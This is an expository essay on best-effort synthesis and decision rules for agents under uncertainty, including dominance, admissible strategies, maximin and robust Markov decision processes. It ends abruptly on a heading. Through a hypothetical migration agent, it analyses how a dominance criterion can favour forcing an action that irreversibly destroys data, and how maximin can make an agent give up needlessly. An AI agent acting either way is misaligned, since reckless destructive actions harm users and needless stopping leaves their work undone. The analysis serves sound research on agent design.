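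When the goal is *E* → φ, no strategy that loads in the first step dominates one that does nothing, even though any port that follows the rules is certain to scrap C-3PO if he does nothing. For example, a port might start with more boxes than he can load in one step. If he does nothing, it breaks its rules and spares him. If he loads, it announces the ship's departure and scraps him. Doing nothing satisfies *E* → φ against this port, because the port has broken the assumption *E*, but loading does not.

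### What 2EXPTIME means

Best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf goals. A problem is in 2EXPTIME if some algorithm solves every input of length *n* within about 2^(2^p(*n*)) steps, where *p* is a polynomial. If *p*(*n*) = *n*, an input of length 5 could take 2³² steps, or about four billion, and an input of length 6 could take 2⁶⁴, more than four billion times as many. "Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any other in the class, so every algorithm that solves it has this kind of growth on some inputs.

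The growth comes mainly from translating the formula into an automaton, which can have a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's length. Solving the games does not add another exponential. An earlier approach expressed the problem in a language called Strategy Logic and gave an upper bound with four exponentials instead of two.

Classical synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and best-effort synthesis can't be easier. A non-dominated strategy enforces the goal whenever any strategy does, so a program that finds one also determines whether a guarantee exists. In the worst case, then, computing a non-dominated strategy is no harder than learning that there is no guarantee, which is the point of the paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". But this result only compares growth rates, and one program can still take several times as long as another in the same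 complexity class.

### Why tasks that end are easier

An LTL goal may concern what happens infinitely often, so there may be no moment at which the agent has succeeded. The automaton for such a goal labels each situation with a number, and an infinite run succeeds if the smallest label that recurs infinitely often is even. Solving a game with this rule takes time exponential in the number of distinct labels. With an LTLf goal, the agent only has to reach a final situation and stop, so the tool can solve the hostile game by backward marking and the cooperative game by breadth-first search, both in time proportional to the size of the graph.

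LTLf has the same worst case, because its automata can also be doubly exponential in size. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance et al., 2026) describes that growth as rare in practice, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) says that LTLf tools scale better than any earlier tools for reactive synthesis.

A method with a worse worst-case bound can run faster in practice. *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2024) compares three methods for a related problem, in which the agent must achieve at least a backup goal if some of its inputs turn out to be unreliable. The method with the worst bound ran fastest, and the one with the best bound ran slowest.

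### How long the computation takes in practice

*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) tests the algorithm on a counting game. The environment may ask the agent to add one to a binary counter, and the agent may grant or ignore each request. The agent succeeds when every bit is 1. The agent can assume that the environment will at some point make at least *K* requests in a row. An 8-bit counter that starts at zero needs 255 additions, so the agent cannot guarantee success when *K* is 10.

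Their tool, BeSyft, stores the graph symbolically, as logical formulas over a few yes-or-no variables, instead of listing every situation. They built it in three versions:

- The monolithic version translates ¬*E*, *E* → φ and *E* ∧ φ separately.
- The explicit-compositional version translates only *E* and φ, builds the three automata from these two, and shrinks each as far as possible.
- The symbolic-compositional version also translates only *E* and φ, but joins them into one graph and changes only which situations count as final in each game.

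The experiments covered 100 instances, with up to 10 bits and *K* up to 10, on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. No version solved an instance with more than 8 bits. At 8 bits, the symbolic-compositional version solved every instance and was orders of magnitude faster than the other two, which ran out of time once *K* reached 8. It spent most of its time translating formulas and less than 10% on the cooperative game. On some instances it outperformed a standard tool that looks only for a strategy that guarantees success, apparently because that tool translates *E* → φ as a single large formula.

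In many planning problems the goal is short but the description of the world is long, so translating that description into a formula is wasteful. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore wrote a second tool, BeSyftP, that works directly on the planning domain. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but is only EXPTIME-complete (a single exponential) in the size of the domain.

BeSyftP was tested on variants of the arch-building task, in which a robot has to place objects in a line while a human can interfere. The robot cannot guarantee success in any of these variants. With one object and a limit of 1,200 seconds, the older approach of translating the domain into a formula handled up to 6 locations, while BeSyftP handled 1,000. With six objects, BeSyftP handled only 10 locations, because extra objects make the goal longer as well as the domain larger. A version that looked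 only for a strategy that guarantees success finished in 20–25% less time, but in these tasks it could only show that no such strategy exists.

Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) present a newer planner in *FONDANT* that saves work when the goal is to make certain facts true. Its actions can require facts to be true but never false, so an additional true fact cannot hurt the agent. For example, an agent that can guarantee success with a working backup can still do so if the disk is also sound. The planner therefore stores only the smallest sets of facts that suffice. Aminof and colleagues tested it on 47 problems from BeSyftP's public collection and 222 problems from eight domains previously used to test planners that look only for guarantees. It solved at least as many problems as the rival tools in every domain, and more in some. It was slower on small and medium-sized problems and faster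 on large ones.

These experiments support the claim that solving the extra game takes little computation once a tool has built the graph. However, they use small, regular puzzles, and the harder problem is often building the graph at all.

### Comparing strategies on sequences of inputs

Some researchers compare strategies against fixed sequences of events rather than against environment strategies. *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) introduced remorse-free dominance. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well on a ranked list of objectives for every sequence of outside disturbances. Someone who uses the dominating strategy will therefore never wish afterwards that they had used the other one.

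The paper's example is a driver assistance system whose main goal is to keep the car safe and whose secondary goal is to avoid braking. A distance sensor gives a warning when an obstacle appears. No strategy guarantees safety, because a tire may fail just when the car needs to brake. The paper compares never braking, always braking, and braking only after a warning. Always braking is worse than braking only after a warning, because the car also brakes when there is no danger.

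The choice between the other two depends on the model. A simple model leaves out lanes, so a car that ignores a warning may hit the obstacle or may pass it safely in another lane. Neither strategy dominates, since braking could prove unnecessary. A refined model includes lanes and gives a warning only when the obstacle is in the car's own lane. Braking after a warning then dominates both alternatives. Damm and Finkbeiner call a model optimal if it has a dominant strategy that stays dominant under any refinement, and they give an algorithm that checks this. When no strategy is dominant, a designer may do better to add a missing fact to the model than to look for a cleverer way to choose.

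*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) uses a similar idea. An input sequence is hopeful if some output sequence would achieve the goal on it, and a good-enough strategy must succeed on every hopeful sequence. Suppose a system must grant a request infinitely often, and must also withhold a grant infinitely often when there is no request. It can't guarantee this, because the requests may stop forever. But if it grants exactly when there is a request, it succeeds on every hopeful sequence.

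Finding a good-enough strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete, but one may not exist. For example, suppose the agent must announce at every step whether the next input will be true. Every input sequence is hopeful, since some sequence of announcements would be correct for it. But no strategy is good enough, because the agent would have to know the future. Every strategy is still non-dominated, because some environment makes all its announcements correct.

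Comparing on sequences and comparing on environment strategies can also give different rankings. In this constructed case, an agent sends one request to a server and chooses a short or a long timeout:

| The server's rule | Short timeout | Long timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer quickly | Success | Success |
| Always answer slowly | Failure | Success |
| Never answer | Failure | Failure |
| Answer quickly if the timeout is short, and otherwise never | Success | Failure |

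If the server's behaviour is fixed in advance, only the first three rows matter, and the long timeout dominates the short one and is good enough. The last row describes a server that reacts to the agent's choice. If such servers are included, neither timeout dominates the other.

The comparison on sequences is more useful if the server ignores the timeout. An LTL assumption cannot express this independence, because it restricts one run at a time, and independence relates what happens in one run to what would have happened in another. A designer therefore has to decide which comparison fits the environment.

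### What an agent built on a language model lacks

All these algorithms need an explicit model of the environment and a formal goal. FONDANT, for example, reads a file, written in the standard planning language PDDL, that lists the relevant facts and every possible effect of each action. A language-model agent usually starts with a request in ordinary language and a set of tools, such as a browser and a command line, and nobody has listed everything that a command or website might do in response.

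A guarantee can fail if the model leaves out a possible outcome. The migration game treats "ready" as a certain win because migrating with a backup leads only to "done". If the backup could be corrupt, the agent would be wrong to count on that win. The planners also assume that the agent always knows which situation it is in, but an agent may not be able to tell whether a command that returned no error worked.

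The goal raises similar problems. "Eventually migrated, and never lost" is a usable formula only after someone has decided what counts as lost and how the agent can detect it. Users also change their requests while an agent is working. De Giacomo and colleagues let an agent take on a new goal partway through a task without losing its progress on the old one, but each new goal must also be an LTLf formula. Their work on agents in business processes likewise depends on formal goals and a formal description of the process.

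A language model could draft both the model and the formula, but the algorithm's guarantees would then apply only to that draft. The agent could also skip the computation and ask itself at each step whether it can guarantee success and, if not, whether success is still possible. Solving the two games answers these questions, but without a model the agent would be guessing.

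## Does doing one's best rule out recklessness?

An agent that follows a non-dominated strategy never wastes a chance of success, but the definition doesn't limit what the agent may risk for that chance. In the migration example, the definition favours the only one of the three strategies that can destroy the database.

If only success counts, FORCE dominates both RETRY and STOP. Retrying first and forcing the migration only if the server doesn't respond would also be non-dominated, but it too would destroy the data if the server stays down and the disk is faulty.

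Suppose the designer had written only "eventually migrated" and now adds "and no data is lost". The addition changes nothing, because it turns none of FORCE's successes into failures. FORCE loses data only on a faulty disk, where the migration fails anyway. The same is true of adding a requirement against any harm that occurs only in failed attempts.

In the full payoff table, none of the three strategies dominates another, so all three are acceptable and the agent has no reason to prefer one. FORCE would still be non-dominated if losing the data scored −1,000,000 instead of −100, because dominance depends only on which strategy does better in each environment, not on how much better.

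### Where the recklessness comes from

Part of the problem is that the goal counts only success or failure. Promptly reporting that the task couldn't be completed and destroying a database both count as failure, so by that measure an agent loses nothing by risking the database instead of settling for the report.

The agent also has more freedom once the goal has become impossible, because De Giacomo and colleagues then require only that an action's preconditions hold. Preconditions state when an agent is able to perform an action, and they need not exclude harmful actions. If the agent knows that the disk is faulty and the backup server has not answered, it counts as doing its best whether it reports the problem or forces a migration that is certain to destroy the data.

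Payoffs would settle that last case, since reporting scores higher than destroying the data. But they would still leave many strategies that do not dominate each other, and choosing among those is a gamble. The agent is like the player in matching pennies, except that it may lose the database if it picks badly. If it chose at random among RETRY, STOP and FORCE, it would put the data at risk one time in three.

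### Giving up a guarantee for a cheaper success

With a yes-or-no goal, an agent that can guarantee success has to do so, since any other strategy would be dominated. This no longer holds when the agent also tries to minimize cost. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which an agent, usually a robot, tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Each action has a cost, such as energy, and a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. One strategy dominates another if it never costs more and sometimes costs less.

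In the paper's worked game, one route guarantees arrival at a total cost of at most 10. Late on this route the agent comes to a fork. One branch always costs 9 and the other costs between 2 and 9, so taking the second dominates taking the first. At the start, the agent could instead take a shortcut. The shortcut costs 1 if the environment lets the agent through at once, but the environment can also keep it going round a loop forever. Taking the shortcut is non-dominated, because a cost of 1 is lower than any possible cost on the guaranteed route.

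The general test shows why. Let guarantee(*h*) be the lowest worst-case cost that any strategy can secure after history *h*. A strategy σ is non-dominated if and only if it meets one of two conditions at every history that it can reach and at which the agent is to move:

1. σ's best possible cost is below guarantee(*h*).
2. σ always costs exactly guarantee(*h*), and no strategy that keeps this guarantee could ever cost less.

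The shortcut meets condition 1 at the start, since 1 is below 10. Condition 1 places no limit on σ's own worst case, so a strategy with a good enough best case can meet it even if its worst case is arbitrarily bad or never reaches the goal. The same reasoning applies to payoffs, where higher is better. FORCE can score 10, more than the 2 that STOP guarantees, and the −100 is not part of the comparison.

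Muvvala and colleagues describe strategies such as the shortcut as optimistic, and propose admissible winning strategies as a remedy. A strategy is admissible winning if no other strategy dominates it and it guarantees success from every history it can reach where some strategy could guarantee it. In the worked game, only the guaranteed route with the better branch qualifies. An admissible winning strategy always exists, but it may not have the lowest worst-case cost, since it only has to guarantee reaching the goal.

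Admissible strategies and admissible winning strategies can both require memory. An agent that has passed up a guarantee must keep a chance of doing better than that guarantee, so the right move can depend on how it got where it is. In one of the paper's games, two routes lead to the same junction. Both continuations are acceptable on one route, but on the other the agent has passed up a guarantee of a low cost, so only the continuation with the lower best-case cost is acceptable. A designer can avoid this complication with a narrower rule: among the strategies with the lowest worst-case cost, choose one with the lowest best-case cost. At least one memoryless strategy always satisfies this rule.

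Muvvala and colleagues illustrate the difference in a grid where a robot must reach a goal square without entering lava or meeting another player. Each move uses 1 unit of the robot's budget. In one layout, the robot can guarantee arrival only with a budget of at least 12, by taking a long way round. With a budget of 5, it can reach the goal only if the other player cooperates. In a second layout, the robot can guarantee arrival from its starting position. Under a non-dominated strategy it may still go west and give up the guarantee, but under an admissible winning strategy it goes north and keeps it.

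A robot arm faces a similar choice when it can put a box either in its own area, which a human can't reach, or in a shared area, where the work takes less effort. The admissible winning strategy uses the robot's own area and always completes the task. The optimistic strategy uses the shared area and takes less effort if the human cooperates, but it lets the human force the robot to violate the task. In a version of the arch-building task where no strategy guarantees success, the remedy only requires a non-dominated strategy, and the robot keeps trying.

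In the migration, as in the arch example, the agent has no guarantee to protect at the start, so FORCE is also admissible winning. The remedy would require the agent to migrate with a backup, but only after the server had answered. The costs in these games don't help either. They measure what the robot uses on its way to the goal, so a robot that waits forever and one that drives into lava both have infinite cost.

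### Hoping that the environment is not hopeless

A companion paper deals with positions where success is possible but not guaranteed. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, show that dominance hardly narrows the choice there, since every action that keeps success possible belongs to some non-dominated strategy. They therefore add an order of priorities:

1. If the agent can guarantee success, it does so, and takes advantage of any cooperation.
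2. If it can't, it avoids every position from which success would be impossible, while keeping some way to reach the goal.
3. If it can't do that either, it assumes that the environment is not hopeless and prepares for the worst case under that assumption.

In this paper, a hopeless environment is one that can make success impossible whatever the agent does. In one demonstration, a robot has to dry an object and then arrange it with others, but a human could move the object out of the robot's reach. The robot can't prevent this at first, so it acts on hope and goes to grasp the object. Once it holds the object, it can keep the task achievable from then on. It moves the object to a suitable spot and waits for a chance to finish. This is sensible because the robot depends on hope only briefly and the worst result is an unfinished task.

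The same priorities are dangerous in the migration. After a failed retry, the agent cannot guarantee that success stays possible, because a report ends the attempt and a forced migration may fail. It therefore has to plan as if the environment is not hopeless. A faulty disk is hopeless because it defeats every remaining move, so the agent leaves it out of its plan. It also rules out reporting, because a report makes success impossible. It then forces the migration, although a faulty disk is the case in which forcing does harm. Muvvala and Lahijanian acknowledge that an agent may be too optimistic when it has to rely on hope, and they leave the problem to future work.

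### Always one more try

A milder form of over-optimism appears when an agent can keep trying without penalty. *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game in which a player repeatedly asks another player for help. The player receives 2 if the other helps, 1 if it stops asking, and 0 if it goes on asking forever without success. An agent that keeps retrying a server but can report the problem at any time is in much the same position.

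The player can try *k* times and then settle, for any number *k*, or it can try forever:

| When the other player first helps | Try *k* times, then settle | Try *k* + 1 times, then settle | Try forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one of the first *k* tries | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On try *k* + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Trying once more never does worse, and it does better in the second row, so every strategy that eventually stops is dominated by one that stops a little later. Trying forever is the only non-dominated strategy, since it does better than stopping at any given limit if help comes just after that limit. But it doesn't dominate any of the strategies that stop, because it scores 0 in the last row and they score 1.

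This can't happen with a yes-or-no goal, because every dominated strategy is then dominated by a non-dominated one. If settling were also worth 0, the player would lose nothing by trying forever, so that strategy would dominate every strategy that stops. With a third possible payoff, the rule can fail. An agent that insisted on a non-dominated strategy would then have to risk the worst result, even though it could guarantee a better one.

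Basset and colleagues respond by comparing chains, which are sequences of strategies in which each dominates the one before. One chain does at least as well as another if, for each strategy in the second, the first contains a strategy that does at least as well. The strategies "try once", "try twice" and so on form a maximal chain, meaning that no other chain improves on it. This chain represents the sensible advice to try many times but not forever. For games that assign a payoff to each of finitely many end positions and 0 to a run that never ends, they prove that for every strategy with finite memory, some maximal chain or strategy does at least as well and can be described by a simple kind of automaton. A computer can quickly check whether one such chain dominates another.

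The advice sets no limit on the number of tries, though, and an agent has to stop eventually. If a deadline allows at most 20 tries, trying 20 times and then settling dominates every other strategy. If each try instead carries a small penalty, no strategy dominates another, because stopping earlier is better if help never comes and trying longer is better if help comes on the next attempt. Dominance is then no longer a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't determine when to stop either.

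### Is the stated goal to blame?

A defender of the criterion can reply that the designer asked for the wrong thing. If a destroyed database is worse than a delayed migration, the goal should have reflected that. Muvvala and Lahijanian's experiments with tic-tac-toe support this reply. When the goal is to win, a draw counts as a failure, so a program that moves second treats almost any move as acceptable and can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. When the goal is to win or draw, the same method secures at least a draw and still takes a win if the opponent allows one. Muvvala and Lahijanian conclude that the stated goal determines how optimistic the program is.

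How the designer corrects the goal matters. Following Faella's suggestion of an additional goal, the designer might keep "complete the migration" as the main goal and use "protect the data" to choose among the non-dominated strategies. But all of those strategies force the migration if the server stays silent, because dominance has already eliminated the strategies that would protect the data.

The designer could instead weaken the goal to "lose no data, and either migrate or report". RETRY and STOP both guarantee this but FORCE does not, so the weaker goal rules out FORCE. But the agent could then give up at once, because an immediate report meets the weaker goal as fully as a migration does.

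A goal with two levels does better. De Giacomo and colleagues let a designer list objectives of increasing difficulty, where any run that meets a harder one also meets the easier ones. At every point the agent must guarantee as many objectives as it can and keep as many of the others as possible within reach. Suppose the easier objective is "lose no data, and either migrate or report", and the harder one is "lose no data, and migrate". Only RETRY qualifies, because it guarantees the easier objective and keeps the harder one possible. FORCE fails to guarantee the easier objective, and STOP makes the harder one impossible. The method is practical for long lists because the extra computation grows only with the square of the number of objectives.

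Weighted objectives are less reliable here. Cao and colleagues assign each objective a weight of at most 1 and look for the strategy with the highest total. They offer two ways of counting the total, which can favor different strategies. In their example, a robot can either visit room 1 with certainty or take a path that leads to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5, depending on the environment. The robot should go to room 1 if only objectives guaranteed in advance count, but it should take the other path if the total achieved in the worst run counts.

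If "lose no data" and "migrate" are separate objectives, both ways of counting rule out FORCE, which may achieve neither. But they rank RETRY and STOP equally, since both strategies guarantee that no data is lost and neither guarantees the migration. Minor objectives can also outweigh a major one. Even if protecting the data has the maximum weight of 1, a strategy that sacrifices it to guarantee two minor objectives weighted 0.6 each would score higher.

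The defender is therefore right that a better goal can produce good behaviour in the migration example. In the two-level version, though, the requirement that data safety hold against every environment protects the data, rather than dominance. That requirement is a hard limit, and the designer had to know in advance that the data needed protecting.

The reply is weaker when the goal consists of numerical payoffs. Every outcome in the migration table already has a value, including the loss of the data, and FORCE is still non-dominated. The payoffs in the game of asking for help are also explicit, and the only non-dominated strategy is to never stop asking. A designer could change the numbers to get different behaviour, but the new numbers would no longer describe what the outcomes are worth.

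## Is it safer to prepare for the worst case?

Dominance keeps FORCE in the running because of what it can achieve when the disk is sound. An agent that judged each strategy by its worst outcome would reject FORCE at once. The standard rule of this kind is maximin, which selects the strategy whose worst outcome is best. If p(σ, γ) is the payoff of strategy σ against environment γ, then:

security(σ) = the lowest p(σ, γ) over all γ in Γ

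Maximin selects a strategy with the highest security level. In the migration example, the levels are 1 for RETRY, 2 for STOP and −100 for FORCE. Maximin therefore selects STOP, which protects the data, but the agent never tries the backup server again.

### A game against nature

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the rule into statistics around 1940. A statistician often has to make a decision without knowing which probability distribution produced the data, and the loss depends on both the decision and the distribution. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, analysed this problem as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In the version described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, nature chooses the random process, the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, and nature's payoff is the statistician's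 expected loss. Minimizing the statistician's largest loss is the same as maximizing the statistician's smallest payoff, so "minimax" and "maximin" name the same rule here.

The central theorem about these games is that each player can guarantee a certain expected result even if the opponent knows the player's strategy (Karlin and Peres, *Game Theory, Alive*, 2015). To do so, the player may have to choose at random. Suppose option A scores 2 or 3 depending on nature's choice, and option B scores 4 or 1. Always choosing A guarantees 2. Choosing A with probability ¾ and B with probability ¼ averages 2.5 whatever nature does, as long as nature can't see which option came up before it moves. Randomizing doesn't help in the migration, because RETRY and FORCE both score below 2 on a faulty disk, so any mixture that includes them does too.

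In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich lists the conditions under which Wald's rule applies: the agent decides before learning the true state of the world, its list of possible states includes the true one, and it knows nothing about which states are more likely.

### When every strategy ties

Suppose each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. If no strategy guarantees success, every strategy fails against some environment, so its security level (its worst-case score) is 0. RETRY, STOP and FORCE then tie, even with a strategy that deliberately wipes the disk. Similarly, Sniedovich notes that if options must meet a requirement and none meets it in every scenario, the maximin problem has no solution. Classical synthesis likewise returns "unrealizable" when no strategy guarantees success.

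Sniedovich also describes a fallback of preferring the option that meets the requirement in the largest share of scenarios. In the migration, that share is two thirds for FORCE, one third for RETRY and zero for STOP. A designer could change these shares by listing several kinds of disk fault separately, but FORCE would still come first because it succeeds wherever RETRY does. Counting scenarios is therefore as reckless here as choosing by dominance.

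### Giving up to save one point

Payoffs break the tie, but they make the agent too cautious. Maximin selects STOP over RETRY because its worst-case payoff is 2 rather than 1, and no other difference between the two strategies affects the choice. It would still select STOP if a successful migration were worth 10,000 instead of 10, or if the server had come back on 999 of the last 1,000 nights. Retrying would have scored 10 on each of those 999 nights and one point less than stopping on the other.

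The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar complaint in 1951, as Sniedovich recounts. In Arrow's example, one action yields either 100 or 0, and the other always yields 1. Maximin chooses the sure 1. Arrow objected that nature has no motive for keeping anyone from the 100, and that further observation would never change the choice. Records of past nights can change a maximin decision only if they rule out an environment.

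Sniedovich's example compares five projects for protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The most expensive costs $12 million and prevents all damage. The next most expensive costs $6 million and prevents all damage in four of the five scenarios, but allows $7 million of damage in the fifth, for a total of $13 million. Maximin selects the $12 million project, which costs twice as much in four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth. Sniedovich suggests viewing such extra costs as an insurance premium. Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how likely the fifth scenario is, and maximin does not use that probability.

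### Harsanyi's objection and the reply

The economist John Harsanyi turned this complaint into a general argument against maximin. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed that people choosing their society's basic institutions without knowing their own place in it would use the rule. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that it already fails in ordinary life. In his example, a person in New York has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, so maximin requires the person to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

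Under maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi attributes this problem to a lack of continuity. As the probability of an accident approaches zero, its influence on the decision should too, but maximin gives it full weight until it becomes impossible. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable choices, but only when their expected utility is close to the highest available.

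A defender of maximin can reply that Harsanyi's traveller knows roughly how rare plane crashes are. When nobody can assign probabilities, it is harder to object that the agent gives an unlikely outcome too much weight. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* calls maximin a tempting rule for regulators in that position, possibly including those who deal with artificial intelligence, but also warns of serious problems with it. The defence is most convincing when the worst outcome is also irreversible, since an agent that has destroyed the only copy of a database can't do better next time. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify maximin, because death in a plane crash is irreversible and people still have good reason to fly.

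This defence justifies choosing STOP over FORCE in the migration example, but not choosing STOP over RETRY, although maximin treats the two comparisons alike. Choosing STOP over FORCE gives up at most 8 points to avoid a possible loss of 102, when the agent has no idea how often disks fail. Choosing STOP over RETRY gives up 8 points to avoid losing 1 point, and the worst result of a retry is a late report, which does no irreversible harm.

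An agent can also calculate worst cases without basing its whole decision on them. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whom Sniedovich quotes, describe an imagined malevolent nature as a way to test how fragile a decision rule is. An agent using the calculation this way would flag the −100 in FORCE's row and use another criterion to choose between RETRY and STOP.

### Considering a set of probabilities

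An agent may know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) develops a version of maximin for this case. It starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, but the subject isn't told how many of each are in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn, but prefer to bet on urn A for either colour. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black in urn B would both need a probability below one half.

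A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose the subject thinks that the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%. Judged by the least favourable probability in that range, a bet on either colour has a 40% chance of winning, compared with 50% for urn A. In general, if *C* is the set of probability distributions that the agent considers possible:

value(σ) = the lowest expected utility of σ under any distribution in *C*

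The agent chooses the strategy with the highest value. This rule is ordinary expected utility maximization if *C* contains a single distribution, and maximin if *C* contains every distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of these are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. Two give the rule its character:

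- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever urn B contains.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers.

Besides certainty-independence, standard expected utility theory requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same uncertain option. This rules out any benefit from hedging.

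For the migration, suppose the agent believes that the backup server returns with a probability between 30% and 80%, and that if it does not, the disk is faulty with a probability of at most 10%. The least favourable combination for RETRY and FORCE is a 30% chance that the server returns and, for FORCE, a 10% chance of a faulty disk if it does not:

| Strategy | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
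| RETRY | 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.70 |
| STOP | 2.00 |
| FORCE | 0.30 × 10 + 0.63 × 8 − 0.07 × 100 = 1.04 |

The agent now retries the server and still avoids the gamble with the data. RETRY beats STOP if the server's chance of returning is greater than one in nine under every distribution in the set.

The result depends heavily on which probabilities are in the set. If the set includes the possibility that the server is almost certainly gone, STOP is again the best choice. If every probability of a faulty disk in the set is at most 1%, the value of FORCE rises to about 7.8 and the agent risks the data after all. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that preferences of a certain form reveal such a set, but it doesn't determine which set a designer should give an agent.

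### Robust Markov decision processes

Computer scientists apply the same idea to tasks with many steps. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state. The agent tries to maximize its expected return, which is the average total of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable probabilities in the set. A policy here is a strategy for choosing actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

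Finding such a policy is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an algorithm that handles every large case efficiently. The problem becomes tractable under s-rectangularity, the condition that the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in the others. The standard method is robust value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the best result the agent can secure there, assuming the worst probabilities allowed in that state, until the values barely change.

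Preparing for the worst case protects the agent from wrong estimates, but not from bad luck. A policy with a good worst-case average can still occasionally produce a disastrous run.

The method can also be needlessly pessimistic. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind makes little sense. Several policies may also perform equally well in the worst case but differently in other cases.

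Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in state 1, where it earns nothing, and wants to reach state 2, where each step earns 1. From state 2 it falls back to state 1 half of the time. In state 1 it can choose between two actions. Action *a*₁ leads to state 2 with probability ξ and action *a*₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ is an unknown number between 0 and 0.5. Let β be the probability with which the agent chooses *a*₁. It then leaves state 1 with probability *q* = ξ(2 − β) at each step. With a reward *n* steps ahead counting 0.9ⁿ times its face value, the expected return works out as:

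return = 0.9*q* / (0.055 + 0.09*q*)

| ξ | Always *a*₁ (β = 1) | Always *a*₂ (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

In the worst case, ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves state 1, so every policy returns 0 and robust value iteration would accept any of them. But whenever ξ is above 0, always choosing *a*₂ does better than any other policy, so it dominates them all. The paper's figure caption gives β = 1 as the best-effort policy, but this is a mistake, since the formula and the rest of the text support β = 0.

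### Breaking ties in the worst case

Abate and colleagues therefore look for an optimal robust best-effort policy, which has to meet two conditions:

1. No other policy has a higher expected return under the least favourable probabilities.
2. No other policy dominates it across the probabilities in the set.

Such a policy provably exists whenever the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. Expected return changes continuously as the policy changes, and the set of policies includes its own limits. So for any chain of policies in which each dominates the one before, some policy does at least as well as every member of the chain. Zorn's lemma then implies that some policy is non-dominated. At least one non-dominated policy must also have the best worst case, because any policy that dominates one with the best worst case has an equally good worst case itself.

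The proof depends on this smoothness. It would fail for Basset and colleagues' game of repeatedly asking for help, because the worst payoff there is 1 for any limit on the number of tries but 0 for trying forever.

The algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages and stops as soon as one is left:

1. Find all policies with the best worst-case return.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the highest return under the most favourable probabilities.
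3. Take one of the remaining policies and find the least and most favourable probabilities for it. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as the probabilities start to improve from the worst case towards the best.
4. Among these, keep the actions whose value rises most slowly just before the best case, since they lose least if the probabilities fall slightly short of it.

The agent can use any policy that remains after all four stages. If the probabilities vary in only one state, the return is a ratio of two linear functions of those probabilities. On a straight line between the worst and best cases, the values and slopes at the two ends completely determine this ratio, so policies that still tie after the last stage are equally good all along the line. In the two-state example, only one policy remains after the second stage, because always choosing *a*₂ returns 6.21 at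 ξ = 0.5 and every other policy returns less.

The experiments use a grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. It can move in each direction with either of two actions. One slips with a fixed probability, and the other is never more likely to slip and may be less likely. The two tie in the worst case, but only the one that may slip less is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used tool for analysing such models, tended to keep whichever action came first in the input. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the best-effort action in 21% of states when that action always came second and in 85% when it always came first. Adding the algorithm's second stage raised the share to 100% in every test.

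The extra computation was modest. On the 10,000-state grid, the running time rose from about 49 seconds to 54. On the smallest grid it nearly doubled, but only from 2 seconds to 4. Abate and colleagues also wrote a simple program for more general sets of probabilities. On a 900-state grid, the second stage raised that program's running time from about 163 seconds to 274, while comparing slopes instead raised it only to about 172.

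The criterion helps only when actions tie for the best worst case, and these grids are designed to have such a tie at every move. If a failed retry in the migration scored 2 instead of 1, RETRY and STOP would have the same worst case and RETRY would dominate STOP, so the agent would retry. At the actual payoff of 1, STOP alone has the best worst case, so the agent still gives up. Abate and colleagues suggest that future work also consider policies whose worst case is slightly below the best. A tolerance of one point would be enough to include RETRY.

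### A pessimistic agent with mentors

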